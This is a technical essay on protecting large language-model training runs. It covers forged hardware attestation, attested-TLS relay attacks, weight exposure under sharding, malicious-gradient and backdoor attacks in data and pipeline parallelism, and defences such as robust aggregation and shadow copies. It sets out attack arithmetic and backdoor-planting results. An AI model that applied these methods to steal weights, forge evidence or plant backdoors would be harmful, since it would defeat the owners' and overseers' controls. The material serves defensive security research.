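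The operator can reduce the risk by first updating all 128 servers that hold the same sixteenth, because an attacker can then no longer collect a complete current copy from the servers not yet updated. This works only if each part of a checkpoint has its own key and the operator doesn't move that sixteenth back to a server that hasn't been updated.

### Stop, drain or accept the risk

When a serious flaw is discovered during a training run, whether to interrupt the run depends on who could exploit the flaw, whether a fix exists and how long the fix takes to install. An operator training on its own machines may be able to wait for a planned interruption if the flaw only helps someone who already has administrator access to the host. Waiting is riskier for a tenant who distrusts the operator, because the protection is meant to stop those administrators. The tenant can't install the firmware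 itself, so it can only refuse to release the next key until the attestation evidence shows the fix.

If a fix is available, stopping the run is usually the best choice. A two-hour stop takes up about 0.15% of a 54-day run. If theft of the model would cost its owner at least as much as the computing time used to train it, stopping is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of theft by more than about 0.15 percentage points. A public tool for exploiting the flaw could easily raise the risk by more than that. Draining makes sense when the flaw is less urgent or when replicas limit the disruption.

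The choice is much harder when no fix is available. A 90-day run that began on AMD servers on 1 January 2025 would have been on day 34 when AMD disclosed the flaw and on day 64 when Google released its tools. A tenant on Google Cloud could have confirmed the fix from its servers' evidence on day 34 and carried on. A tenant whose operator had to wait for a June BIOS would have finished training on 31 March without being able to patch. On Zen 5 servers, the run would have ended a week before AMD listed them as affected.

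That second tenant could have moved its latest checkpoint to a patched cluster, paused for months or accepted the risk. Moving is best if another cluster has room, and day 64 was a sensible deadline. Until then, an attacker still had to work out the method alone, so accepting the risk might have been defensible, though not for a model that a well-funded government would want to steal.

After any of these updates, the owner should restart the virtual machines and issue new group and checkpoint keys, because an attacker may have copied the old ones. The new keys protect the rest of the run from the flaw the update fixed, but not from physical attacks, which no firmware update can rule out.

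## What one machine with false evidence exposes

TEE.fail, a physical attack on servers announced in October 2025, extracts the keys used to produce their attestation evidence. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer pass as a genuine, fully updated machine. Other research, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, found that a client can check a genuine machine's evidence and still be connected to a different machine. In both cases, a key broker could send keys to a machine that should never have joined the run. How much of the model this exposes depends on how the developer divided the weights and the keys.

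### Forged evidence for Intel CPUs and borrowed evidence for GPUs

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) put the equipment cost at under $1,000, while earlier work on such attacks had cited about $170,000. They tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5. They extracted a key from an Intel server with the best possible status, "UpToDate", and could use it to sign any SGX or TDX report they liked. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected.

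The attack on AMD was narrower. It recovered signing keys belonging to software inside a confidential virtual machine, not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. Such an attack could expose secrets that a tenant holds in memory, but this result alone doesn't let anyone forge those reports.

Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation without stealing an NVIDIA key. They presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, while running their workloads with no protection. The verifier relies on the CPU's evidence to show which server a GPU is in, so if that evidence is forged, eight genuine GPU reports can't show that the GPUs are in that server.

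Intel and AMD both replied that their products' stated protections don't cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that a microcode update can't fix the problem, so the affected processors will probably stay vulnerable as long as they are in use.

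Intel could still revoke individual keys. The researchers had built a bot that issued false attestations with a genuine key, and in November 2025 Intel updated its revocation lists so that verifiers would reject those attestations. Intel warned that a verifier using an old cached list would still accept them. Revocation also requires Intel to know which key was stolen, and a thief who wanted a frontier model would not reveal the key by publishing a bot.

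### Connections that end at the wrong machine

The Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol encrypts most internet connections. Attested TLS adds evidence so that a client knows the connection ends inside a trusted execution environment. Sardar's group found two separate problems with attested TLS.

The first is diversion, in which an attacker steers a client's connection to another server. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two protocols that allow this because they send attestation evidence in place of the server's usual certificate. The client learns what software the server runs but no longer checks which server it is. Training clusters are especially prone to this attack because thousands of servers boot the same image and have the same measurements.

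The second is a relay attack, in which the client accepts one machine's evidence while talking to another. The vulnerability number CVE-2026-33697 belongs to this problem, although SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) treats the two problems as one. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways to bind evidence to a connection. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks, and found all seven insecure.

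| What the evidence is bound to | Where it is used |
|---|---|
| 1. The client's TLS nonce | Meta's AI system |
| 2. The client's attestation nonce | None listed |
| 3. An early exporter, a value TLS derives early in the connection | None listed |
| 4. The server's public key | None listed |
| 5. Numbers 2 and 3 | None listed |
| 6. Numbers 2 and 4 | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project |
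| 7. Numbers 2, 3 and 4 | A draft IETF standard |

All seven supply the evidence during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. Sardar and colleagues conclude that this may never be enough to bind the evidence to the data sent afterward.

Cocos AI, a platform for multi-party confidential computing, published an advisory in March 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697* lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as vulnerable on both AMD and Intel hardware. In July, the consortium's project archived its code, the IETF draft was withdrawn, and Edgeless Systems published its own advisory for Contrast. SC Media identifies the Meta system as Private Processing, which serves WhatsApp. The researchers' timeline of responses has no entry for Meta.

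The severity of the relay problem depends on what else has to go wrong. According to NVD, an attacker in the Cocos AI case may be able to extract the server's temporary private key for the connection. Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that such a leak requires a physical attack when attested TLS is well designed, so it is enough to know that the machine is in a safe place. Sardar and colleagues maintain that the attack works without physical access. They disagree partly because Sakurai excludes keys that leak through bugs in the workload. The owner of a training run should take such leaks into account, because the servers run a lot of software for weeks.

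In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar proposes fixing this by attesting after the handshake, and formal analysis of the fix is still under way. It would suit a training cluster, which needs to repeat its checks during the run anyway. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) also binds evidence to the state of the current connection, but keeps a separate check of the server's identity. Both checks are worthwhile, because a worker should confirm that its peer is the particular server on the membership list and that it has the right software.

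*C8s* joins its nodes in a mesh of attested TLS connections. It isn't in the researchers' table, but anyone who built a training cluster this way would need to find out when the evidence is sent and what that evidence is bound to.

### Why one compromised chip is enough

A verifier with no list of its own accepts any chip that the manufacturer has certified. Let *A* be the set of chips it accepts and *C* the set of chips whose keys someone has stolen. The evidence can be trusted only if

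*A* ∩ *C* = ∅.

If *A* contains every chip of a given generation, one stolen key anywhere in the world breaks this condition. Guarding the 2,048 servers in the cluster doesn't help, because an attacker can buy another server and take its key. The attacker could also use the stolen key to forge evidence for many machines at once, unless the verifier rejects a chip it has already admitted.

The operator can most easily exploit this because it chooses the machines. An outsider would also have to get a false machine onto the cluster's network and into the job.

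*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, points out that adding machines can help integrity but hurts confidentiality. If several operators run the same calculation, one honest operator can expose a false result. But an attacker can steal a secret from any machine that holds it, so a run with 2,048 servers has 2,048 places to steal it from.

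### How much of the model the machine receives

The table assumes that one of 2,048 eight-GPU servers presents false evidence and that the model has 405 billion parameters, as Llama 3 did. The first two rows are for comparison, since the full model would not have fitted in one of Meta's servers.

| How the developer divides the model | Weights the false server sees | Share of the training text it processes |
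|---|---|---|
| A full copy on every server | All | 1/2,048 |
| Fully sharded across all servers | All, during each step | 1/2,048 |
| Tensor parallelism across 16 servers | A sixteenth of every split matrix | 1/128, as activations |
| Pipeline parallelism across 16 servers | All of a sixteenth of the layers | 1/128, as text or activations |

Full sharding protects the model against a stolen disk but not against a server that joins the cluster with false evidence. Each server stores only about 200 million parameters, but it has to fetch the rest, one layer at a time, to do its part of the calculation. The false server can save each layer as it arrives and have the whole model after one training step.

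In Llama 3's layout, tensor parallelism wouldn't have reduced what a server with false evidence exposed, because all eight pieces of each matrix were in the same server. That server would have received a sixteenth of the model as complete layers, which would have revealed a lot about the design but not formed a working model. The optimizer state was divided further, so the server would have held only 1/2,048 of it.

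An attacker with several false servers needs one from each pipeline stage. If *k* false servers land in random stages, the expected share of the model they receive is

1 − (15/16)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Sixteen false servers placed at random would collect about 64% of the stages on average, and collecting every stage would take about 54. An operator that chooses where each server goes needs only 16. A single false server could also collect the stages one at a time by repeatedly pretending to fail and rejoining at a different stage. The pieces would come from different training steps and so fit together less well, but the mismatch would be smaller late in a run, when the weights change slowly. To prevent this, a server that returns after a repair should go back to the same stage.

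Newer hardware makes the exposure worse. Eight B200 GPUs together have about 1,500 gigabytes of memory, enough for all 810 gigabytes of Llama 3's weights. If a developer uses this memory to shorten the pipeline, each server holds a larger part of the model. A 72-GPU rack admitted on a single false result could hold a much larger model.

The training text needs separate protection. The first pipeline stage reads the text itself, and later stages receive activations, intermediate values from which someone might recover parts of the text. But if the broker releases one key for the whole dataset, a false server can decrypt whatever parts of the dataset it can download, however small its share of the calculation.

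### One cluster key or many

These figures assume that the false server can read only what the others send it. If all 2,048 servers encrypt their traffic with one key, the false server can also decrypt any traffic it records from the network. In Llama 3's layout the servers exchange updated weights at every step, so a false server working with a few malicious switches could collect the entire model instead of a sixteenth of it.

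This has already happened on a smaller scale. Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, shares a single master key among all its validators. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one node's enclave and, without having to forge any evidence, used it to obtain the master key, which broke confidentiality for the whole network.

Alternatively, the cluster could give each server keys only for the peers it works with. In Llama 3's layout, a server exchanges gradients and weights with the 127 others that hold the same sixteenth of the model, and activations with its neighbours in the pipeline. The cluster could use one key for each sixteenth and one for each copy of the model, for a total of 16 + 128 = 144 keys. Each server would hold two of them.

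| Keys | Number in the cluster | What a false server can read if it can also record all network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| One for the cluster | 1 | All weights and activations sent between servers |
| One per sixteenth and one per copy | 144 | Its own sixteenth, and the activations of one copy |
| One per communicating pair | About 132,000 | Its own sixteenth, and the activations it sends or receives |

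Group keys protect the weights as well as pairwise keys do, because every server in the group already holds the same sixteenth of the weights. Pairwise keys protect the activations better. They also identify the sender, whereas any server with a group key can impersonate another member of the group. This matters if an attacker uses a false server to alter gradients as well as read them.

Replacing group keys also takes fewer messages. When a server leaves, the membership service has to send new keys to one group of 128 and one of 16, or 144 messages instead of 2,048. Over Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions, that comes to about 60,000 messages at most, compared with 858,000 for a single cluster key. Every server still needs the new membership list.

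No arrangement of keys helps with a fully sharded model, because the other servers deliberately send each member all the weights.

### Registers of known devices

An owner can shrink *A* from all certified chips to those it has listed. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does this for CPUs. The organisation that manages the machines issues a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and a verifier compares this identifier with the one in the evidence. The verifier then rejects evidence signed with a key stolen from an unlisted chip, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that chip.

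In Sakurai's tests, registering a CPU took about 7 milliseconds and the extra check about 5. At that rate, registering the 4,096 CPUs in a Llama-sized cluster would take about half a minute, not counting the time needed to confirm where each one is. The organisation can also revoke a machine without waiting for Intel or AMD.

Several alternatives exist:

- **Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements** work in much the same way but only for Intel processors. They use an identifier that the owner can reset. This helps if someone stole a chip's keys before delivery, because a reset invalidates endorsements of the old identity. Sakurai lists resettable identifiers as future work for TEE Anchor.
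- **AMD's VLEK** replaces the chip's own signing key with one assigned to a particular cloud company. AMD's documents suggest that it is meant only for cloud companies.
- **Data Center Execution Assurance** ties the CPU's evidence to a TPM that the cloud company has certified. Sakurai objects that reading the TPM takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, but a training cluster would hardly notice this. The stronger objection is that the TPM is one more component that attackers can break.
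- **The Proof of Cloud Alliance** keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Methods of registration include members going to see the machine, and additions need a majority vote.

The last is the most interesting for a tenant who distrusts the operator, because the others mostly rely on a list that the operator signs. Witnesses could inspect 2,048 servers before a run, but they could not return every time one failed, so they would have to register the spare servers during the same visit.

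The big cloud companies differ in whether their evidence shows where a machine is running. According to the Ritual engineer's post, Azure's evidence includes a signature showing that the machine is in Azure, and AWS signs its evidence itself. Google Cloud's evidence for Intel and AMD confidential virtual machines had no such signature, so someone could run Google's published firmware at home and get evidence that looked the same. The engineer reported that Google was working on a fix.

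A register of CPUs should also list the GPUs in each server. This is easy to do because NVIDIA gives every GPU its own identity certificate, as Gu and colleagues describe. A verifier could then reject a report borrowed from a GPU elsewhere. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) instead places NVIDIA's report inside the CPU's signed report, so that one signature covers both. That prevents an attacker from mixing reports from different machines only if the CPU's key is safe, so the register is more important after TEE.fail.

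### GPU fingerprints and proof of location

Alpay and Alpay developed timing fingerprints for rented GPUs that can't produce signed evidence. During six hours at full load, an RTX 5090's fingerprint varied by a median of 0.09 clock cycles. Their classifier distinguished this GPU from another Blackwell chip with 100% accuracy, but the two were different products. Attesting a training cluster would require distinguishing 16,384 GPUs of the same model, and Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier studies for that.

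The method may not work on GPUs in confidential mode, because NVIDIA restricts precise timers there. A fingerprint is also a set of measurements with no hardware signature, so a host that recorded one might be able to replay it.

Their location check uses the time a signal takes to travel. If a computer at a known place measures a round trip of ρ seconds to the server, the server can be no further away than

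*r* = ½ρκ*c*,

where *c* is the speed of light and κ ≈ 2/3 allows for the slower speed in optical fibre. For the B200 they tested, the shortest round trip was 0.79 milliseconds, which gives 79 kilometres. Combining the results from 168 measuring points placed it within 44 kilometres of the advertised data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. A V100 could be placed only to within 270 kilometres.

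An operator can make a server seem further away by adding delay but can't make it seem closer. The check can therefore catch a provider that runs a job in the wrong country. It can't tell a guarded hall from a workshop across the road where someone would carry out a physical attack.

### Where physical security falls short

Intel and AMD leave their customers to rely mainly on guards and locked doors. The Ritual engineer describes six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres and considers it very hard for an outsider to get equipment in and out unnoticed. But the engineer estimates that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, so an insider wouldn't need long. A government could also order the cloud company to cooperate and forbid it to tell the customer.

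Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's Milan processors. Someone with that secret should be able to derive the signing key for every firmware version, so a verifier could no longer trust the version numbers in a report. Tom's Hardware reports on another such attack, Fabricked, which lets a malicious cloud host read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge AMD's attestation reports.

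A register doesn't help if the stolen key belongs to a listed server. The owner's remaining protection is to give each server very little. The broker can encrypt each sixteenth of a checkpoint under its own key and give a server only the key for its stage. It can also encrypt each portion of the training text under a separate key and release that key shortly before the server needs it. In Llama 3's layout, a false server would then get at most a sixteenth of the weights and 1/128 of the text. This makes the cluster less flexible, because a spare server can't take over a different stage until the broker has approved it for that stage's keys.

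## What one machine sending false gradients can do

A server that joins the run with false evidence can tamper with the model as well as steal from it, because ordinary training software doesn't check what each server puts into an all-reduce. Computer scientists call a participant that may send anything "Byzantine", and have studied Byzantine workers in machine learning for over a decade, mostly with small models.

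### Why a plain average fails

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one malicious worker can set an average to any value it likes. Suppose *n* workers send gradients *g*<sub>1</sub> to *g*<sub>*n*</sub>, and the last worker wants the average to be *U*. It sends

*g*<sub>*n*</sub> = *nU* − (*g*<sub>1</sub> + … + *g*<sub>*n*−1</sub>),

so the average is

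(*g*<sub>1</sub> + … + *g*<sub>*n*−1</sub> + *g*<sub>*n*</sub>) / *n* = *nU* / *n* = *U*.

In an example with four workers training a two-parameter model, three honest workers send (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), which average (2, 2). To reverse the step, the fourth must make the average *U* = (−2, −2). It sends 4 × (−2, −2) − (6, 6) = (−14, −14). The total is then (−8, −8), and the average is (−2, −2).

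To hit *U* exactly, the attacker has to know the other workers' gradients. An attacker who doesn't know them can make a fair guess, because honest workers are all estimating the same gradient *g*. In a run with 128 copies of the model, reversing the step takes a contribution of about

128 × (−*g*) − 127*g* = −255*g*.

Anyone who looked at this contribution would notice that it was 255 times the normal size. But an ordinary all-reduce adds gradients together as they travel, so the developer normally sees only the total, which is the usual size.

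Developers commonly clip the combined gradient, scaling it down if its length exceeds a limit *c*. This limits the size of the step but not its direction. If one worker sends an enormous vector, the honest contributions hardly affect the total, and clipping produces a step of length *c* in almost exactly the direction the attacker chose. Monitoring the length before clipping would reveal this crude attack, but not the more careful one above.

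### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues proposed replacing the average with a rule they called Krum. A central machine, the parameter server, collects all the gradients and gives each one a score:

*s*(*i*) = Σ ‖*g*<sub>*i*</sub> − *g*<sub>*j*</sub>‖²,

where the sum covers only the *n* − *f* − 2 gradients closest to *g*<sub>*i*</sub>, and *f* is the number of malicious workers the rule has to tolerate. The server uses the gradient with the lowest score and discards the rest.

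Krum needs at least five workers to tolerate one attacker, so the example needs a fourth honest worker, with gradient (2, 2). The attacker now has to send (−18, −18). The honest gradients score 2, 3, 3 and 7, the false one scores 1,522, and Krum selects (2, 2).

The proof that Krum works has several conditions:

- The number of workers must satisfy 2*f* + 2 < *n*. With 128 copies, Krum could tolerate up to 62 malicious workers.
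- Honest workers must draw their data at random from the same source.
- The gradient must be large compared with the random noise in one worker's estimate. For 128 workers and one attacker, the published formula requires it to be about 16 times as large.
- The parameter server must be reliable.

Krum's computing time is proportional to *n*²(*d* + log *n*), where *n* is the number of copies and *d* is the number of parameters. With 128 copies, the server would have to compare 8,128 pairs of gradients at every step. Krum also wastes most of the work, because it keeps only one gradient, which has about √128 ≈ 11 times as much noise as the average of all 128. A variant called MultiKrum averages several of the best-scoring gradients. Engineers often preferred it, but nobody had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

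### Small deviations that pass the defences

Krum assumes that false gradients lie far from honest ones. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that attackers can do serious damage while staying close. In their experiments, workers send updated parameters instead of gradients. The malicious workers use their own honest results to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter, and then all report

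μ + *z*σ.

The attackers choose *z* so that a few honest workers will probably lie even further out, which makes the false value look like the middle of the group. For example, 24 malicious workers out of 50 need two honest workers beyond them to make a majority. The other 48, or 96%, fall below those two, which gives *z* ≈ 1.75. They don't need to see anyone else's data to do this.

Baruch and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with about a million parameters, trained by 51 workers. The classifier reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. In the attack, about 20% of the workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation.

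| How the server combined the results | Relative fall in accuracy | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean, which drops extreme values of each parameter | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan, which applies Krum and then trims | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The plain average did best because the honest workers diluted the shift to about 0.2σ, whereas Krum could select a malicious worker's result outright. But a server that went back to plain averaging would be vulnerable to the simpler attack.

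The same method can plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger. With 24% of the workers malicious, images with a bright square in one corner fooled the classifier 81 to 95% of the time under the three defences. Accuracy on ordinary images fell to between 52 and 56%, which might not alarm a developer who didn't know what accuracy to expect.

A single false server in a run with 128 copies has much less influence. If it shifts its gradient by σ, the average moves by σ/128, while ordinary noise moves the average by σ/√128, about 11 times as much, so no check of a single step could separate the two. But the shift always points the same way, so after *T* steps it adds up to *T*σ/128, while the noise adds up to only about σ√(*T*/128). They are equal after 128 steps, and after 12,800 the shift is ten times as large. The real effect would be smaller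 because the honest gradients tend to correct the drift, which this calculation leaves out.

### Defences that use each worker's history

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that attackers can cause an error that further training doesn't remove under any aggregation rule that ignores what each worker sent in earlier steps. Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean all ignore this history.

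Their remedy has two parts. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients, called momentum, instead of the latest gradient:

*m*<sub>*i*</sub> ← β*m*<sub>*i*</sub> + (1 − β)*g*<sub>*i*</sub>.

With β = 0.99, this averages over roughly the last 100 steps. An honest worker's noise shrinks by a factor of ten or more, while a steady push in one direction stays the same size and becomes easier to detect. The server then starts from the previous step's result *v* and limits how far each worker can pull it:

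*v*<sub>new</sub> = *v* + (1/*n*) Σ (*m*<sub>*i*</sub> − *v*) × min(1, τ / ‖*m*<sub>*i*</sub> − *v*‖).

This rule, centered clipping, lets one worker move the result by at most τ/*n*. The published guarantee covers up to 10% malicious workers. In tests training an image classifier with 25 workers, 5 or 11 of them malicious, centered clipping did best against almost every attack.

Karimireddy and colleagues also found that Krum and median-based rules can fail even when there is no attacker. They trained a model to recognize handwritten digits on a dataset where half the images showed one digit and a quarter showed another. The rules treated gradients from the rarer digits as outliers, so the model learned only the two common ones. This would be a serious fault in language-model training, where the text includes many rare languages and subjects.

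A defence based on history works only if workers keep the same identities. If a different group could be malicious at every step, no method would converge. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering the participants in advance. Attestation can help because it ties each worker to a hardware identity. When a server returns from repair with new keys, the owner should keep the server's old record of suspicious gradients. Otherwise an attacker could clear the record by faking a failure.

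### Robust averaging inside an all-reduce

Krum and centered clipping both need to be given each worker's gradient separately, which an ordinary all-reduce prevents. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov et al., 2021) solves this by dividing the gradient into *n* parts and assigning each worker one part to combine. The worker receives that part of every other worker's gradient, applies centered clipping and sends back the result. This takes little more traffic than an efficient all-reduce.

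A malicious worker could still give a wrong result for the part of the gradient it combines, so each worker has to publish a hash of its result before the group draws a random direction. The other workers then measure their contributions along that direction, and the measurements add up to zero only if the result is right.

At each step the protocol also picks random workers as validators, which recalculate other workers' gradients instead of computing their own. In a test with 16 workers, seven of them malicious, using two validators per step took an eighth of the computing power and was enough for an image classifier to recover from every attack. The protocol usually expelled all seven attackers within 150 steps.

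Validators have to read the text that the other workers trained on. Gorbunov and colleagues assume that everyone has access to all the data. That assumption conflicts with giving each server keys to only a small part of the text.

### False activations and backdoors in a pipeline

The methods described so far protect only the averaging between copies. In a pipeline, a server also sends activations to the next stage and gradients to the previous one, so a server that sends false values can spoil the results of all 16 servers in its copy.

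In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) put trusted machines between the stages to compare each worker's messages with a running average for that stage. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model on 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. When the attackers replaced activations with zeros, the model's validation loss (its prediction error on text kept out of training) rose from 3.82 to 11.76 without SENTINEL's checks, but was 3.81 with them.

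SENTINEL missed every attack that reversed the signs of numbers in the gradients. These attacks raised the loss to between 3.89 and 3.99. A frontier developer would care about an increase of that size, though Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that the attacks SENTINEL misses do limited damage. In the largest test, with 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, SENTINEL caught 69% of the malicious workers. It also requires honest first and last stages, an honest majority in every other stage, and an initial period when all workers are honest.

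Monitoring for disruption may not reveal a backdoor, because a good backdoor doesn't disrupt anything. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker control of one of four pipeline stages while fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model on conversations about finance. The attack hardly changed the validation loss, but adding a secret word to harmful requests cut the share of safe responses from 80% to 6%. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of harmful requests.

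### How much of this applies to a frontier run

The owner of a frontier run has some advantages over the defenders in these studies. One false server is less than 1% of the 128 that hold the same part of the model, whereas attackers controlled 20% or more of the workers in most of the experiments. The owner can also shuffle the training text so that every worker draws from the same mixture, which hospitals in a federated job can't do. But an operator that can forge one server's evidence may be able to forge evidence for many servers. The largest model in these tests had about 1% as many parameters as Llama 3 405B, so nobody knows how well the defences would work at that scale.

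In sharded training, the other servers accept whatever new weights the owner of a shard sends them. A false server could therefore change its shard's weights directly instead of sending a false gradient. Robust averaging can't prevent this, because the change happens after the averaging.

The attacker in Ersoy and colleagues' study controlled a quarter of the model's layers, while a server in Llama 3's layout would own 1/2,048 of the parameters. It is unclear whether such a small share is enough to plant a backdoor, but the server could certainly spoil the model by writing enormous values into its parameters.

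Some optimizers also concentrate the work of computing updates. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models from the AI developer Poolside, describes a version of the Muon optimizer in which, for each parameter, one GPU does the compute-intensive part of the update and sends the result to the others. A false result from that GPU would reach all the others.

### Faulty chips that send wrong gradients

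Uncompromised machines sometimes send false gradients. In silent data corruption, a defective chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. This fault caused some of the interruptions in the Llama 3 training run.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests. The researchers paired each one with a healthy server, ran identical training on both and compared the results. On the worst server, 2.9% of the attention layers' output values were wrong. Some servers produced values that were wrong by a factor of more than 100, while three produced no errors in that test. Errors came in bursts, so a short test could easily miss them.

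The error in the gradient was at most 5.1% of the gradient's length, and averaging over 128 copies would reduce that to about 0.04%. During pre-training, the loss curves from faulty and healthy servers looked identical, even though their weights gradually drifted apart.

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each server. Most of the faulty servers changed the model's answers no more than shuffling the data differently would have. But on one server the loss jumped near the end of training, and the finished model scored 0% on a test where the healthy server's model scored 90.8%.

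So most accidental errors do little harm, but the loss curve doesn't reliably reveal them. Baruch and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker could do more damage with equally small errors chosen to push the model in one direction.

Poolside found such a fault in production. One machine's wrong arithmetic made the length of the combined gradient jump to about a million. The same machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs. Poolside now regularly hashes the weights of every copy of the model and checks that the hashes match. This catches a GPU that makes a mistake while updating its own copy. It presumably misses a false gradient already in the average, because every copy then applies the same wrong average. The copies would also match if the owner of a shard sent the same false weights to all of them.

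Other researchers detect errors by looking for the patterns that faulty hardware produces. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) flag suspicious updates and repeat the latest training step, which worked well on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that errors in one part of the attention calculation do lasting damage, so their system recomputes that part. This recomputation and the system's other checks together slow training by 1.65 to 6.76%. An attacker who knew about these methods could probably avoid producing the patterns they detect.

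### What attestation adds

Attestation excludes most of the attackers in these studies. Without it, anyone who could replace the training program on one server could send whatever gradients they liked. If a server's evidence is genuine and its software has no exploitable flaw, the server runs the owner's code, which computes honest gradients. To send false ones, an attacker must forge a report, break into the server after boot or control the owner's software.

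Attestation doesn't check arithmetic, so all 15 of Ma and colleagues' faulty servers could have passed.

Attestation also can't show that the training data are clean. The owner can put a hash of the dataset in the attested configuration, so that every server trains on the agreed files, but someone may have poisoned those files beforehand, and an attested server would still process them as instructed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes attackers who each poison a different stage of post-training. Attacks that can look negligible alone can succeed together.

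### Repeating the work to check it

The most general way to check a gradient is to compute it again on another machine. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which two or more providers run the same training job. If their results differ, a referee compares hashes of their checkpoints to find the first step, and then the first operation within that step, where they disagree. The referee repeats only that operation, so it needs far less computing power than the providers. The client gets the right answer as long as one provider is honest.

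This at least doubles the computing power needed for training. The providers also have to produce bit-for-bit identical results, which is difficult because computers round numbers as they add them, and different GPUs add them in different orders. Verde's software fixes the order but makes training a 1-billion-parameter model about 60% slower, so two providers would use about 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 times the normal computing power. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a different method that reproduced training exactly on three types of GPU, but only for models with up to 117 million parameters.

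A cluster with one type of GPU avoids some of this overhead, and attestation can confirm that every server has the same driver and software. Poolside still had to replace some calculations that gave slightly different results each time they ran.

Mathematical proofs of correct computation would remove the need to trust any provider. But according to Arun and colleagues, producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. One training step of a 125-million-parameter model took about 15 minutes to prove. A method called proof-of-learning takes less work because it reruns only the parts of training in which the weights changed most, but researchers have shown several ways to cheat it.

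Checking a random sample is more affordable. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a shadow copy of the model, which repeats the work of a different copy at each step and compares the gradients. In Llama 3's layout, this would take 16 extra servers, or 0.8% of the cluster. If a false server cheats in *k* steps and the shadow copy picks one of the 128 copies at random each time, the server escapes detection with probability

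(127/128)<sup>*k*</sup>.

The chance of catching the machine reaches 50% after 89 false steps and 99% after 588. At 20 seconds a step, as on Meta's later cluster, those steps take about 30 minutes and 3.3 hours. Ma and colleagues also tried checksums on matrix multiplications, which would have needed less computation, but found them unreliable.

| Check | Extra computing | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
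| Comparing weight hashes | Hashing only | False gradients already in the average, and false shards sent to every copy |
| One shadow copy for 128 copies | 0.8% | A server that cheats only a few times |
| Two validators for 16 workers | 12.5% of the workers' time | The same, but less often |
| Two complete runs and a referee | At least 100% | Cheating by both providers |
| Mathematical proof | At least 10,000 times the original work | Bad data |

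Dolatabadi and colleagues object that random checks are too slow to stop some attacks, which can ruin a model within a few steps, but damage that fast would show up in the loss, and the developer could return to an earlier checkpoint. A shadow copy is more useful against an attack that spreads small changes over many steps. In Ersoy and colleagues' experiments, later safety training removed a backdoor inserted all at once, but not one added gradually. An attacker who wants a lasting backdoor may therefore have to add it gradually and risk many checks.

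The shadow copy's servers will eventually read text from every part of the dataset, so the owner should choose them carefully and keep them out of the operator's control if possible. The attacker also mustn't learn in advance which copy will be checked.

A shadow copy that compares only gradients won't catch a server that alters its own shard. The owner could have two servers calculate each shard's update and make the other servers reject it if the results differ. This would take little extra computing, since the optimizer used less than 1% of each training step in Poolside's larger model. But both servers would need the combined gradient from an independent all-reduce, which would add network traffic.

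When a check finds false gradients, the developer also has to undo their effects. The server may have started sending them hundreds of steps earlier, so returning to the latest checkpoint might not be enough. If the run saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, the developer would need to keep the last seven to go back 588 steps.
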